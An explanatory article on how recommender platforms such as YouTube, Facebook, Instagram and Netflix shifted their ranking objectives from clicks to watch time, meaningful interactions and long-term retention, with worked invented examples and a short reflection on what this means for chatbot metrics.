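# How recommender platforms moved from clicks to long-term satisfaction and retention, and what their record implies for chatbots

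## How recommenders rank items and what an optimization horizon is

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees on a platform, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook and LinkedIn, shows on Netflix, or songs and podcasts on Spotify. These platforms hold far more items than anyone could browse, so the order determines much of what people watch and read, and which creators find an audience.

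Recommenders learn mostly from engagement, meaning what users observably do with items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, counts clicks, likes, comments, reposts and time spent watching as engagement. It distinguishes these from retention, which is whether a user is still active, or still subscribed, after a set period.

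Platforms first ranked items by how likely users were to click on them, and later by slower outcomes such as watch time, survey answers and return visits. This change lengthened the optimization horizon, which is the period after a recommendation during which outcomes count toward the system's objective. The horizon is a few seconds if only clicks count, and a month or more if subscription renewals count.

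### Finding candidates, then ranking them

Recommenders work in two stages because no large model can score millions of videos in the time an app takes to open. A fast search selects a manageable set of candidates from the whole catalog, and a slower, more accurate model ranks them. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's system in this form, and it remains the usual design.

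Platforms draw candidates from several sources and often narrow them down in more than one stage. The For You feed of X (2026), formerly Twitter, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learned search finds elsewhere. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes an intermediate model at LinkedIn that scores tens of thousands of posts per request and must finish within 120 milliseconds for 99% of requests. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, reports that the last ranking stage on Instagram handles only a few hundred posts. An item that drops out early never reaches the final ranker, so a change to the candidate search can alter a feed even when the ranking model stays the same. After ranking, platforms usually adjust the list again, for example to keep it varied.

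### Turning predictions into a score

The ranking stage starts with a model that estimates, for each user and candidate item, the chance that the user will click, like, comment or share, and often an amount as well, such as the seconds the user will spend on the item. The model learns from logs that pair each past showing of an item with what the user did next. The LinkedIn feed model in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) starts with three weeks of such data and takes in new data every day. YouTube says its signals include clicks, watch time (added in 2012), survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes.

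A set of predictions is not yet an order. The platform still has to compare a post that many people will like and few will comment on with a post of the opposite kind. The usual device is a weighted sum:

**score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ**

Each p is a predicted probability or amount, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that behavior. The item with the highest score goes on top. Instagram's engineers call their version a value model. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from YouTube, gives the same weighted sum as an example of the hand-built formulas that most deployed systems use. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces the chain of stages with one model, which still sorts its final list by a sum with fixed weights.

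The predictions are estimates that a platform can check against its logs, but the weights express what the platform wants. Data on likes and comments can't by itself settle how many likes a comment should count for. A formula can also include what users dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that Twitter's published formula gives a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet".

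A simple sum leaves out much of a full ranking algorithm, which Cunningham and colleagues note often has hundreds of additional terms or context-dependent adjustments. A single prediction can also reflect both the post's appeal and the viewer's general habits. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking. A high prediction for someone who likes nearly everything therefore says little about the post, but a fixed weight still counts it in full. Chen and colleagues at Instagram address this by adding terms that measure how far a post exceeds what would be expected from the viewer, the item or the rest of the candidate pool. Because the value model is a formula, they can deploy or withdraw such a term within hours, whereas retraining the predictive model would take far more resources.

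### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a video platform has one free slot and three candidates. All the figures here are invented.

| Item | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Minutes per showing | Minutes per showing, counting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 4% | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 3% | 8 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

A platform that ranks by predicted clicks puts A first, though A might have a striking thumbnail and little substance. A platform that ranks by watch time multiplies the chance of a click by the minutes that follow, which puts B first with 0.40 minutes per showing, against 0.24 for C and 0.05 for A. If the formula counts both clicks and minutes, the same predictions can put either A or B first, depending on the weight given to a click. B stays first if a click counts as one minute of viewing, but A overtakes it once a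 click counts as about six.

Now suppose watching C makes people 20 percentage points more likely to open the app tomorrow for a 30-minute visit, while A and B have no effect on return visits. Each viewer of C then spends an extra 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes on the app, on average. C's total becomes 0.03 × (8 + 6) = 0.42 minutes per showing, just ahead of B.

C's lead is small and depends on a number that is hard to estimate. If the true effect were 17 points, C's score would fall to 0.39 and B would rank first. The number must also measure how much showing C changes whether people return. If C merely attracts people who open the app every day anyway, its viewers will come back more often than B's, but the platform will gain nothing by showing it.

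### Rewards that arrive later

Engineers who want to count tomorrow's visit usually borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The reward is a number attached to what happens after an action, here the minutes watched after a recommendation. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each recommendation in a given situation. Training aims at a policy with a high expected cumulative reward, which adds later rewards to the immediate one:

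**cumulative reward = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …**

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if it is close to 1, even rewards many steps away count almost in full.

In the invented example, if one step is a day and γ = 0.9, C is worth 0.03 × (8 + 0.9 × 6), or 0.402 minutes per showing, and still narrowly beats B. At γ = 0.8, C is worth 0.384, less than B. The discount factor is one way to set the horizon, and a cut-off is another. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) used a cut-off, summing rewards on YouTube over 4 to 10 hours. They trained the policy by policy gradients, a method that raises the probability of recommendations in proportion to the reward that followed them.

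Longer horizons make it harder to decide how much each earlier recommendation contributed to a later outcome, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) gives an example from Spotify. A listener searches for "podcast", finds a show, sees it again in later recommendations, and is still a regular listener sixty days later. The credit could go to the recommendation that introduced the show, the later ones that showed it again, or a personalized playlist that came before any of them. These contributions also depend on one another, since introducing a show may achieve little unless another part of the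 app recommends it again the following week.

Platforms often avoid the wait by using a proxy metric, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for a slow or noisy one. Maystre and colleagues compare this with medical trials that track blood pressure because heart attacks take too long to observe. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple proxy that combines whether a member played a recommended show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. A proxy's usefulness depends on how well it tracks the outcome it replaces. Clicks are a proxy too, and Pan, Tang and colleagues warn that optimizing too hard for them can promote clickbait.

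### What "optimizing for retention" can mean

When people say a platform optimizes for retention, they may mean that engineers train the model to predict retention, that the ranking formula rewards it, or that managers check it before approving a launch. People often confuse these, though the model, the formula and the launch decision can each have their own horizon.

Platforms decide whether to launch a change mostly by running an A/B test, a randomized experiment that compares users who get the changed system with users who keep the existing one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups larger than random variation would explain is an effect of the change.

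Instagram's feed shows the separation between what a model predicts and the measure used to judge the ranking formula. The model predicts behavior toward the post on the screen, such as likes, shares and time spent, and the formula adds up those predictions. But when Chen and colleagues at Instagram re-tested six terms of the formula, they judged five of them mainly by the number of sessions, which they treat as the best available proxy for daily active users. Each session is a separate decision to open the app, and rearranging posts does little to inflate the count. They judged the sixth term by a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. When Instagram first launched that term, the measure rose by 0.63%, and managers accepted a 0.118% fall in time spent on the feed in exchange.

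The layers influence one another. Instagram tunes its weights with an automated search that tries settings in live experiments and checks them against a few headline metrics. A platform that includes sessions among those metrics can end up with weights that favor return visits, even though each prediction in the sum covers only the next few seconds or minutes. The influence is unstable. Instagram launched one term after it raised sessions by 0.066%. After eight weeks of retuning, the term had no detectable effect on sessions in a new experiment, though it still raised time spent on the feed.

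YouTube lengthened the horizon in other parts of its recommender. In the 2019 work, Chen and colleagues trained one of several candidate generators on rewards over hours, while a separate model ranked its candidates. They judged the result mainly by viewing time in tests that ran for days. Wu and colleagues later changed the ranking stage. Their system takes short-term predictions, including the chance of a click and the watch time after it, and learns to combine them into a ranking that maximizes cumulative reward over a longer horizon.

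Netflix's goal has a longer horizon than the rewards it trains on. Pan and colleagues call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical to optimize alone, so they train on proxy rewards. They then use A/B tests to check whether a better proxy score has improved measures of long-term satisfaction.

The managers' layer itself includes several time horizons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish launch experiments, which typically run for one or two weeks, from 6- to 12-month comparisons with a group of users who never received the new features. Company-wide totals such as daily active users and revenue rank above both. A team can pass its two-week test and still miss its goal for the year.

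### Horizons in use

The table lists the main horizons, with a documented use of each. The last column shows which part of the system each horizon belongs to.

| Horizon | Outcome that earns credit | Usual span | Documented use | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opens the item | Seconds | Play-through rate at Netflix, a simple baseline (Pan and colleagues) | Training reward |
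| Viewing | Time spent on the item | Minutes to hours | Watch time at YouTube, added in 2012 | Recommendation signal |
| Session | Rewards from this item and those that follow | Hours | 4 to 10 hours at YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | Training of a candidate generator |
| Weeks | Repeated use of the item or the app | Weeks to months | 60 days of podcast listening at Spotify (Maystre and colleagues) | Estimated value of a recommendation |
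| Renewal | The subscriber pays again | A billing period or more | Retention at Netflix (Pan and colleagues) | Company goal, with proxies for training |

This history matters for chatbots because their makers also collect ratings, session lengths and return visits, and must also choose which of these to predict, which to reward and which to use when judging a new version. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, but wrote that it pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly.

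## Watch time replaces clicks at YouTube

When YouTube began building a recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed them on a single "Trending" page, but few people watched them. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in 2011, wrote in a 2021 account for the company that most viewing at the time came from searches and shared links. By 2011, machine learning could tailor suggestions to each viewer, and YouTube's engineers had set it to maximize clicks.

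### What ranking by clicks did

In August 2011 YouTube overhauled the suggestions it shows beside each video. A staff member explained the change in a forum post, which the creators' blog WillVideoForFood reproduced. The new ranking favored videos with high engagement, which YouTube measured "primarily" by click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Time spent watching counted for less. The staff member reported that users were watching more videos and that suggestions were driving more traffic than ever. Some creators had lost a good part of their audience, and YouTube told them their videos deserved the demotion.

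Goodrow's team gradually came to distrust the rise in views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow, describes users who hopped quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a knockout punch, find a man in his living room talking about it, and then try another video, and perhaps another. Each attempt added a view, so three failed attempts counted three times as much as one video that the viewer wanted and watched to the end.

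Some creators built channels on this. Women whom other users called "reply girls" uploaded responses to popular videos, copied the original's tags so their video would appear beside it, and used thumbnails that showed cleavage. Dozens were active in February 2012, and most of their viewers left within seconds, according to Eördögh in *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls*.

### The change of March 2012

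In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch*, a chapter by Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, recounts the argument in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine that someone searches for how to tie a bow tie and YouTube has two videos. One teaches the knot in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach it. Engineers from Google Search wanted to rank the short one first, but Goodrow preferred the long one. He argued that YouTube's job was to keep people engaged, and that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

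That assumes a link between time and benefit, which would need evidence, and a viewer in a hurry might disagree. Goodrow had a better case for a narrower claim. People who abandon a video after a few seconds probably did not find what the thumbnail led them to expect, and unlike a count of clicks, watch time reflects this.

The proposal also meant fewer ads, at least at first, because YouTube then showed ads only before videos started, and viewers would start fewer videos. Goodrow needed six months to win the argument.

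In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube told creators that clicks would still count, but engagement, and time watched in particular, would become the leading indicator for ranking. It compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Time watched had already been an input in August 2011, so the change mostly increased its weight. The new version went live on March 15, 2012.

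In August 2012 YouTube explained that it now favored suggestions that increased a viewer's total time on the site, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". This meant optimizing for the whole session instead of the click, so a two-minute trailer that led people into an hour of viewing could outrank a ten-minute video after which they left the site. YouTube did not explain how it estimated a video's contribution to the rest of the session, or how it accounted for people who would have watched for an hour anyway.

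### What happened to views and viewing time

Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, according to YouTube. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until the company's data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Views could be expected to fall whether or not viewers benefited, because someone might watch one video instead of three either because they found the right one on the first try or because the video was longer.

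Business Insider, citing the trade magazine AdWeek, also reports that average watch time had risen to four minutes by May 2012, from one minute a year earlier. About ten of those twelve months came before the March change, and they include the overhaul of August 2011. The size of the rise is also hard to reconcile with the fall in views. If total viewing time had stayed the same, 20% fewer views would have raised the average per view by only a quarter. For the average to quadruple despite that drop, total viewing time would have had to more than triple.

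YouTube's statements from 2012 contain no figures for the effect of ranking by watch time. The company wrote that viewing time increased immediately and kept increasing, and summarized the result as "less clicking, more watching". When it extended watch time to search results later that year, it called the experimental results positive but again gave no figures. YouTube evidently ran experiments, but because it published no controlled result, outsiders cannot tell how much the new ranking itself increased viewing.

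In July 2015 YouTube reported that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. This figure also comes from the company, and it includes growth from all causes. In the fall of 2012 executives had set a target of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time, as Efrati also reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. Wojcicki saw more room for growth in attracting new viewers than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much". In 2016, according to Shortform's summary of Doerr's book, engineers made some 150 changes that each raised watch time by about 0.2%, and YouTube reached the target that October. Together, those gains compound to about 35%. They resulted partly from the company's decision in 2012 to make watch time its goal and measure every change against it, but they are not effects of the March launch.

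### How a model of clicks can predict seconds

"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" (2016) describes how YouTube's ranking model estimated watch time with weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds that a user who is shown a video clicks on it, meaning the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. YouTube's engineers changed how much each impression, or showing of a video to a user, counted in training. Impressions that led to a click counted in proportion to the seconds the user then watched, while those without a click counted once.

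Take 1,000 impressions of a video, of which 50 lead to clicks, with 120 seconds of viewing after each. The clicked impressions have a total weight of 50 × 120 = 6,000, and the others have a total weight of 950. If the model has to give all these impressions the same probability p, training minimizes

**loss = −6,000 log p − 950 log(1 − p)**

The loss is smallest when the odds equal the ratio of the two weights:

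**p / (1 − p) = 6,000 / 950 ≈ 6.3**

The true average is 6,000 / 1,000 = 6.0 seconds per impression, so the learned odds are close to the expected watch time. The model outputs the logarithm of the odds, which the system exponentiates to predict watch time.

The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − P), where P is the true chance of a click. This error hardly affects the ranking when every video has a click rate near 5%, but it matters more when click rates differ. A video with 200 clicks of 30 seconds each also averages 6.0 seconds per impression, but its learned odds are 6,000 / 800 = 7.5. The approximation therefore slightly favors videos that attract many short views, which YouTube was trying to demote.

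Clicks would matter a great deal even without this error. A thumbnail that doubles the click rate doubles the expected watch time per impression if the extra viewers stay as long as the others. Wilson's *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm* used data that YouTube opened to creators in 2018 and found that click-through rate was by far the most important predictor of how many views a new video got from recommendations. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the formula.

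The published method also measures a shorter period of viewing than the method YouTube described in 2012. It weights a click by the time spent on that one video, so in this part of the system, whatever the user watches next adds nothing to the click's weight.

### The advantage of long videos

Ranking by watch time tends to favor long videos, even over short ones that suit the viewer better, which engineers call duration bias. It happens because nobody can spend five minutes on a 30-second clip without replaying it.

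YouTube's suggestions may favor longer videos. The Pew Research Center followed them along 174,117 random paths and found that the videos became longer along the way, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Suggests Increasingly Longer Videos, Study Finds* (2018). The suggestions also led toward more popular videos, and 64% of them had over a million views. Each path started from a randomly chosen video, so the length may have risen partly because popular videos are longer than random ones.

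The most detailed evidence comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 320 million daily users at the time of the research. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) drew on over 20 billion viewings and found that watch time rises with a video's length. Over 11 months, the app's recommendations also shifted progressively toward longer videos. The paper attributes this shift to a feedback loop in which a system that aims at watch time shows more long videos, which then make up more of the data for the next model. Weighted logistic regression makes this worse because it weights viewings by seconds watched, which gives long videos more influence. *DVR* (2022) examined several models that predict watch time and found that they overestimated it for long videos, underestimated it for short ones, and recommended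 almost no short videos.

Ranking by the share of a video that people watch would instead favor shorter videos. *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube* (Park, Naaman and Berger, 2016) examined 1,125 random videos and 1,814 viewings by volunteers whose browsers recorded how long they stayed. In both sets, people watched a larger share of shorter videos. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a video's length was associated with a drop of 12 to 15 percentage points in the share watched.

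Zhan and colleagues sort videos into groups by length and compare each viewing only with others in its group. In an invented example, a user watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip and 60 seconds of a five-minute video. The longer video has five times the watch time, but the 12 seconds exceed 70% of viewings in the short group, while the 60 seconds exceed only 40% in the longer group. The model learns to predict this percentile, and the system converts the prediction back into seconds using the group's distribution of watch times.

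In a test on data from the app, ordinary regression on seconds ordered 68.4% of random pairs of viewings correctly, and weighted logistic regression ordered 69.4% correctly. The new method reached about 71.5% with videos split into 20 or 30 groups by length. It reached 70.8% with all videos in one group, where it makes no correction for length, so most of the gain in ordering came from predicting percentiles instead of seconds.

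Zhan and colleagues then ran a 24-hour A/B test in which each version of the system served more than 15 million people. Total watch time rose by 0.746% compared with ordinary regression, while a typical improvement on the app is around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change detectably. Kuaishou adopted the method, but a day's watch time doesn't measure whether people were more content with what they saw. Longer videos also keep their advantage under the method. Once the system converts percentiles back into seconds, the clip in the example scores 12 and the long video 60. Zhan and colleagues intend this, since they regard the extra time people spend on longer videos as a natural effect that watch time predictions should keep.

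*DVR* proposes a different target, watch-time gain, which scores a viewing by how far its watch time exceeds the average for videos of similar length. This removes length from the score, but any method that compares videos of similar length has trouble distinguishing between users who finish a video. If two users watch a ten-second clip to the end, the logs look the same even if one was ready to leave and the other would have happily watched for another minute. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) reports that users who finish videos differ in how often they give explicit feedback. Its method estimates how long each user would have watched if the video had been long enough. The method improved accuracy on three datasets and did well in a live A/B test. It assumes that users would stop at the point of greatest benefit to them, so it doesn't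 account for people who keep watching after they would have been better off stopping.

### How creators adapted

Creators whose views had collapsed called Goodrow to say something on YouTube must be broken. One had quit a job to make videos, which Goodrow described as misleading, and could no longer pay the mortgage.

Alejandra Gaitan, the best-known reply girl, decided to keep posting for two weeks to test the new ranking. She told The Daily Dot that her videos still appeared beside popular ones, but for one to five hours instead of a day or two. Her account suggests that YouTube had weakened the tactic without ending it. It is only one person's account, but it is among the few observations of the change from outside the company.

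Advice on adapting appeared within days. Bounteous' *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012), from a marketing consultancy, said that total seconds watched mattered, whatever the video's length, and offered ways to increase them. By August YouTube had heard from creators who were shortening their videos in the hope that viewers would finish more of each one. Others were making theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them neither tactic would reliably work. A short video gained nothing from a high completion rate unless it also lengthened the session, and a padded one might lose its audience halfway through. The company did not say how many creators had tried either tactic. Longer viewing also left more room for ads, which gave creators a separate reason to hold viewers' attention. A trend toward longer videos would therefore not by itself prove that the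 ranking had caused it.

Creators adapted their titles and thumbnails as well. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow* episode, Fridman said that Derek Muller, who runs the science channel Veritasium, had openly settled on making videos that people would want to finish and giving them clickbait titles. Goodrow saw little wrong with this and compared it to putting an attractive cover on a good book, though YouTube does demote thumbnails that are too racy or sensational. A ranking that multiplies clicks by minutes watched gives creators a reason to do what Muller did. It penalizes a misleading thumbnail only if viewers leave once they notice.

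### Viewing that people regret

Watch time also counts hours that people wish they had spent differently. Goodrow, who in 2011 had argued for using watch time alone, told the podcast about flicking through television channels late at night, ending up watching the action film *Under Siege 2*, and wishing the next day that he had gone to bed or read a book. A ranking by watch time would count that evening as a success. By 2021 Goodrow was writing that "not all watchtime is equal", and YouTube had begun to measure "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate highly in surveys.

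Park and colleagues provide some independent support for YouTube's view that watch time partly reflects a video's value. In both of their datasets, people watched a larger share of a video when it had more likes per view. But they also watched a larger share when its comments were more negative. The researchers suggest that emotionally compelling videos may provoke anger or anxiety as well as hold attention. Their data cannot establish cause, and they measured the share watched rather than total minutes.

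Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that the company had introduced two new internal metrics within two years, after a series of scandals, and was still working out what "quality" meant.

### Demoting tabloid videos

In 2015 YouTube began to demote sensationalist, tabloid-style videos it had noticed on people's homepages. *Stretch* gives the example of a video called "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks after the change, watch time was down by half a percent, but at three months it had risen above its starting point. In 2021 YouTube cited the episode as evidence against the idea that borderline content gets the most engagement, and reported that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits on such videos.

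These appear to be two accounts of the same test. If so, the estimated effect changed sign between the third week and the eleventh. If the 0.5% is an average for the whole period, the effect in the later weeks must have been above 0.5% to offset the early loss. Half a percent is a large effect for a recommender platform, several times the usual improvement at Kuaishou. A team running the usual launch experiment of a week or two would probably have recorded a clear loss and restored the videos. YouTube's experiments run from a week to several months, according to Goodrow.

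YouTube has published no margin of error for either figure, and it chose which result to make public, so this one case cannot show how often short tests mislead. It is also unclear why the effect reversed. Wojcicki and Goodrow believe people sought out more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. The recommender may also have needed several weeks of new data to learn what to show instead, or people put off by the tabloid videos may have started visiting more often. YouTube has not said whether visits rose.

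When the three-week figures came in, YouTube's managers kept the demotion because they thought it improved the experience for viewers and reduced clickbait, not because of its effect on watch time. They accepted the loss before they knew it would reverse.

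## Facebook's weighted score for meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the posts users see when they open the app, by a new measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Facebook assigned points to likes, emoji reactions, comments and shares, and adjusted them for how close the people involved were. It said it was moving away from time spent, a kind of measure YouTube had adopted in place of clicks six years earlier.

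Outsiders know how the score worked mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Many of these documents are posts that employees wrote for one another. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that such posts are easy to misread.

### Two reasons for the change

Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would favor posts from friends and family, and posts that led people to talk to each other, over videos and articles from publishers and businesses. Facebook's stated reason was well-being. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research on social media and stressed how much health and happiness depend on strong relationships. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passively consuming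 media, especially video, was not as good for people as interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

The company had another, less publicized reason. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found memos describing a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Users had been making fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", though teams suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out ordinary people's posts.

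The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On this view, interaction was a better sign than time spent that people would stay. The motives conflict when a post gets many people to interact but leaves them worse off.

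### Choosing the weights in a month

The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working metric by the end of the year. In the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes an internal note from December 21 about how staff chose the weights in just over a month.

Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five of its largest countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff used these answers to adjust the score's weights by hand, whereas later systems trained models directly on survey answers.

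Staff also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From the results, they predicted how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. A comment could therefore get a high weight because it led its recipient to post again. That suited the goal of reviving posting, but it is a poor test of whether an interaction is meaningful, since an argument can also lead people to post again.

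Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the survey work looked quite limited. The note did not mention asking people about the words, pictures or videos they posted, or the comments they might leave on other people's posts. Facebook replied that a "significant amount" of research had led to the metric, and that before launch it had tested the scale three times, at various strengths, on some of its users.

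### The launch formula

Metz gives these points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Shares and messages could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for likes, reactions and comments but different points for events, with 5 for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points according to the relationship between the users, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

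Suppose one post gets 100 likes from close friends. Without a distance reduction, it earns 100 points. Another post gets 20 long, hostile comments, which earn 20 × 30 = 600 points without a distance reduction because the launch formula didn't account for tone. If all the commenters are strangers, the comments still earn 600 × 0.3 = 180 points. Each long comment from a stranger is worth 9 points, so 12 of them would beat the 100 likes.

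These points measure past interactions, but a ranking system has to use predictions. If Facebook applied the same weights to its predictions, a post that every viewer was certain to like would score 1 point per viewer. A post expected to get a long comment from one viewer in 25, and nothing from the other 24, would score 30 / 25 = 1.2 and rank higher.

The full ranking score had many more terms. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the weight on live video could reach 600. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook often demoted a harmful post by halving its score, which would still leave a post with a billion points at the top of a feed.

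### What Facebook measured

According to an internal research note from November 2019, described by Metz, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018, its first year. Likes and comments between users rose, as did daily users and revenue. Consistent with this, Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased daily users.

Accounts conflict on how the score affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. The 2019 note lists time spent looking at News Feed as having risen. Both could be true if time elsewhere on Facebook fell by more than News Feed time rose. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither report gives amounts and the two may use different comparisons.

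In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had become worse, though one memo found that they considered posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Facebook may also have had a controlled comparison. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists an internal document on surveying a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", and a holdout is normally a group of users who keep the old system. The article's one-line summary of the document doesn't give the result. Without it, it's unclear from the published surveys how much of the discontent MSI caused.

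The gains in use were also uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and staff proposed to make up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and video. Daily use had risen early on, but in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

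The metric even became an argument for keeping passive video. A researcher who wanted people to post more tried turning off autoplay, the feature that starts videos without a tap. According to a summary of the experiment in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, the researcher thought ending autoplay might be good for well-being in the abstract but would be difficult to do widely, because MSI fell immediately and Facebook lost long sessions.

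### Publishers' complaints

Facebook had warned publishers to expect less traffic, and many lost traffic. Comscore figures in Hagey and Horwitz show that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums, from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018. The Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* recounts the closure of LittleThings, a site for feel-good stories, whose chief executive said unpaid traffic from Facebook had dropped by 75%. But early data from the analytics firm Chartbeat showed that Facebook traffic across publishers had dropped by only 6%.

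Some publishers also complained about the kind of posts that still did well. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

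BuzzFeed had lost traffic and stood to gain from a change in the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists took its complaint seriously. In November 2018, one of them found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't establish that the ranking was responsible, because upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

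### Political parties' testimony

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company about its new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The parties were explaining their own conduct, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them.

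A Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the Polish account with data on public posts. The analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. The parties' own posts fit the account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender examined only official pages, and the Facebook report does not identify the party that gave the 80% estimate, so that party's claim could still be accurate. The data are better evidence of a change in which posts spread widely than of a general change in what parties posted.

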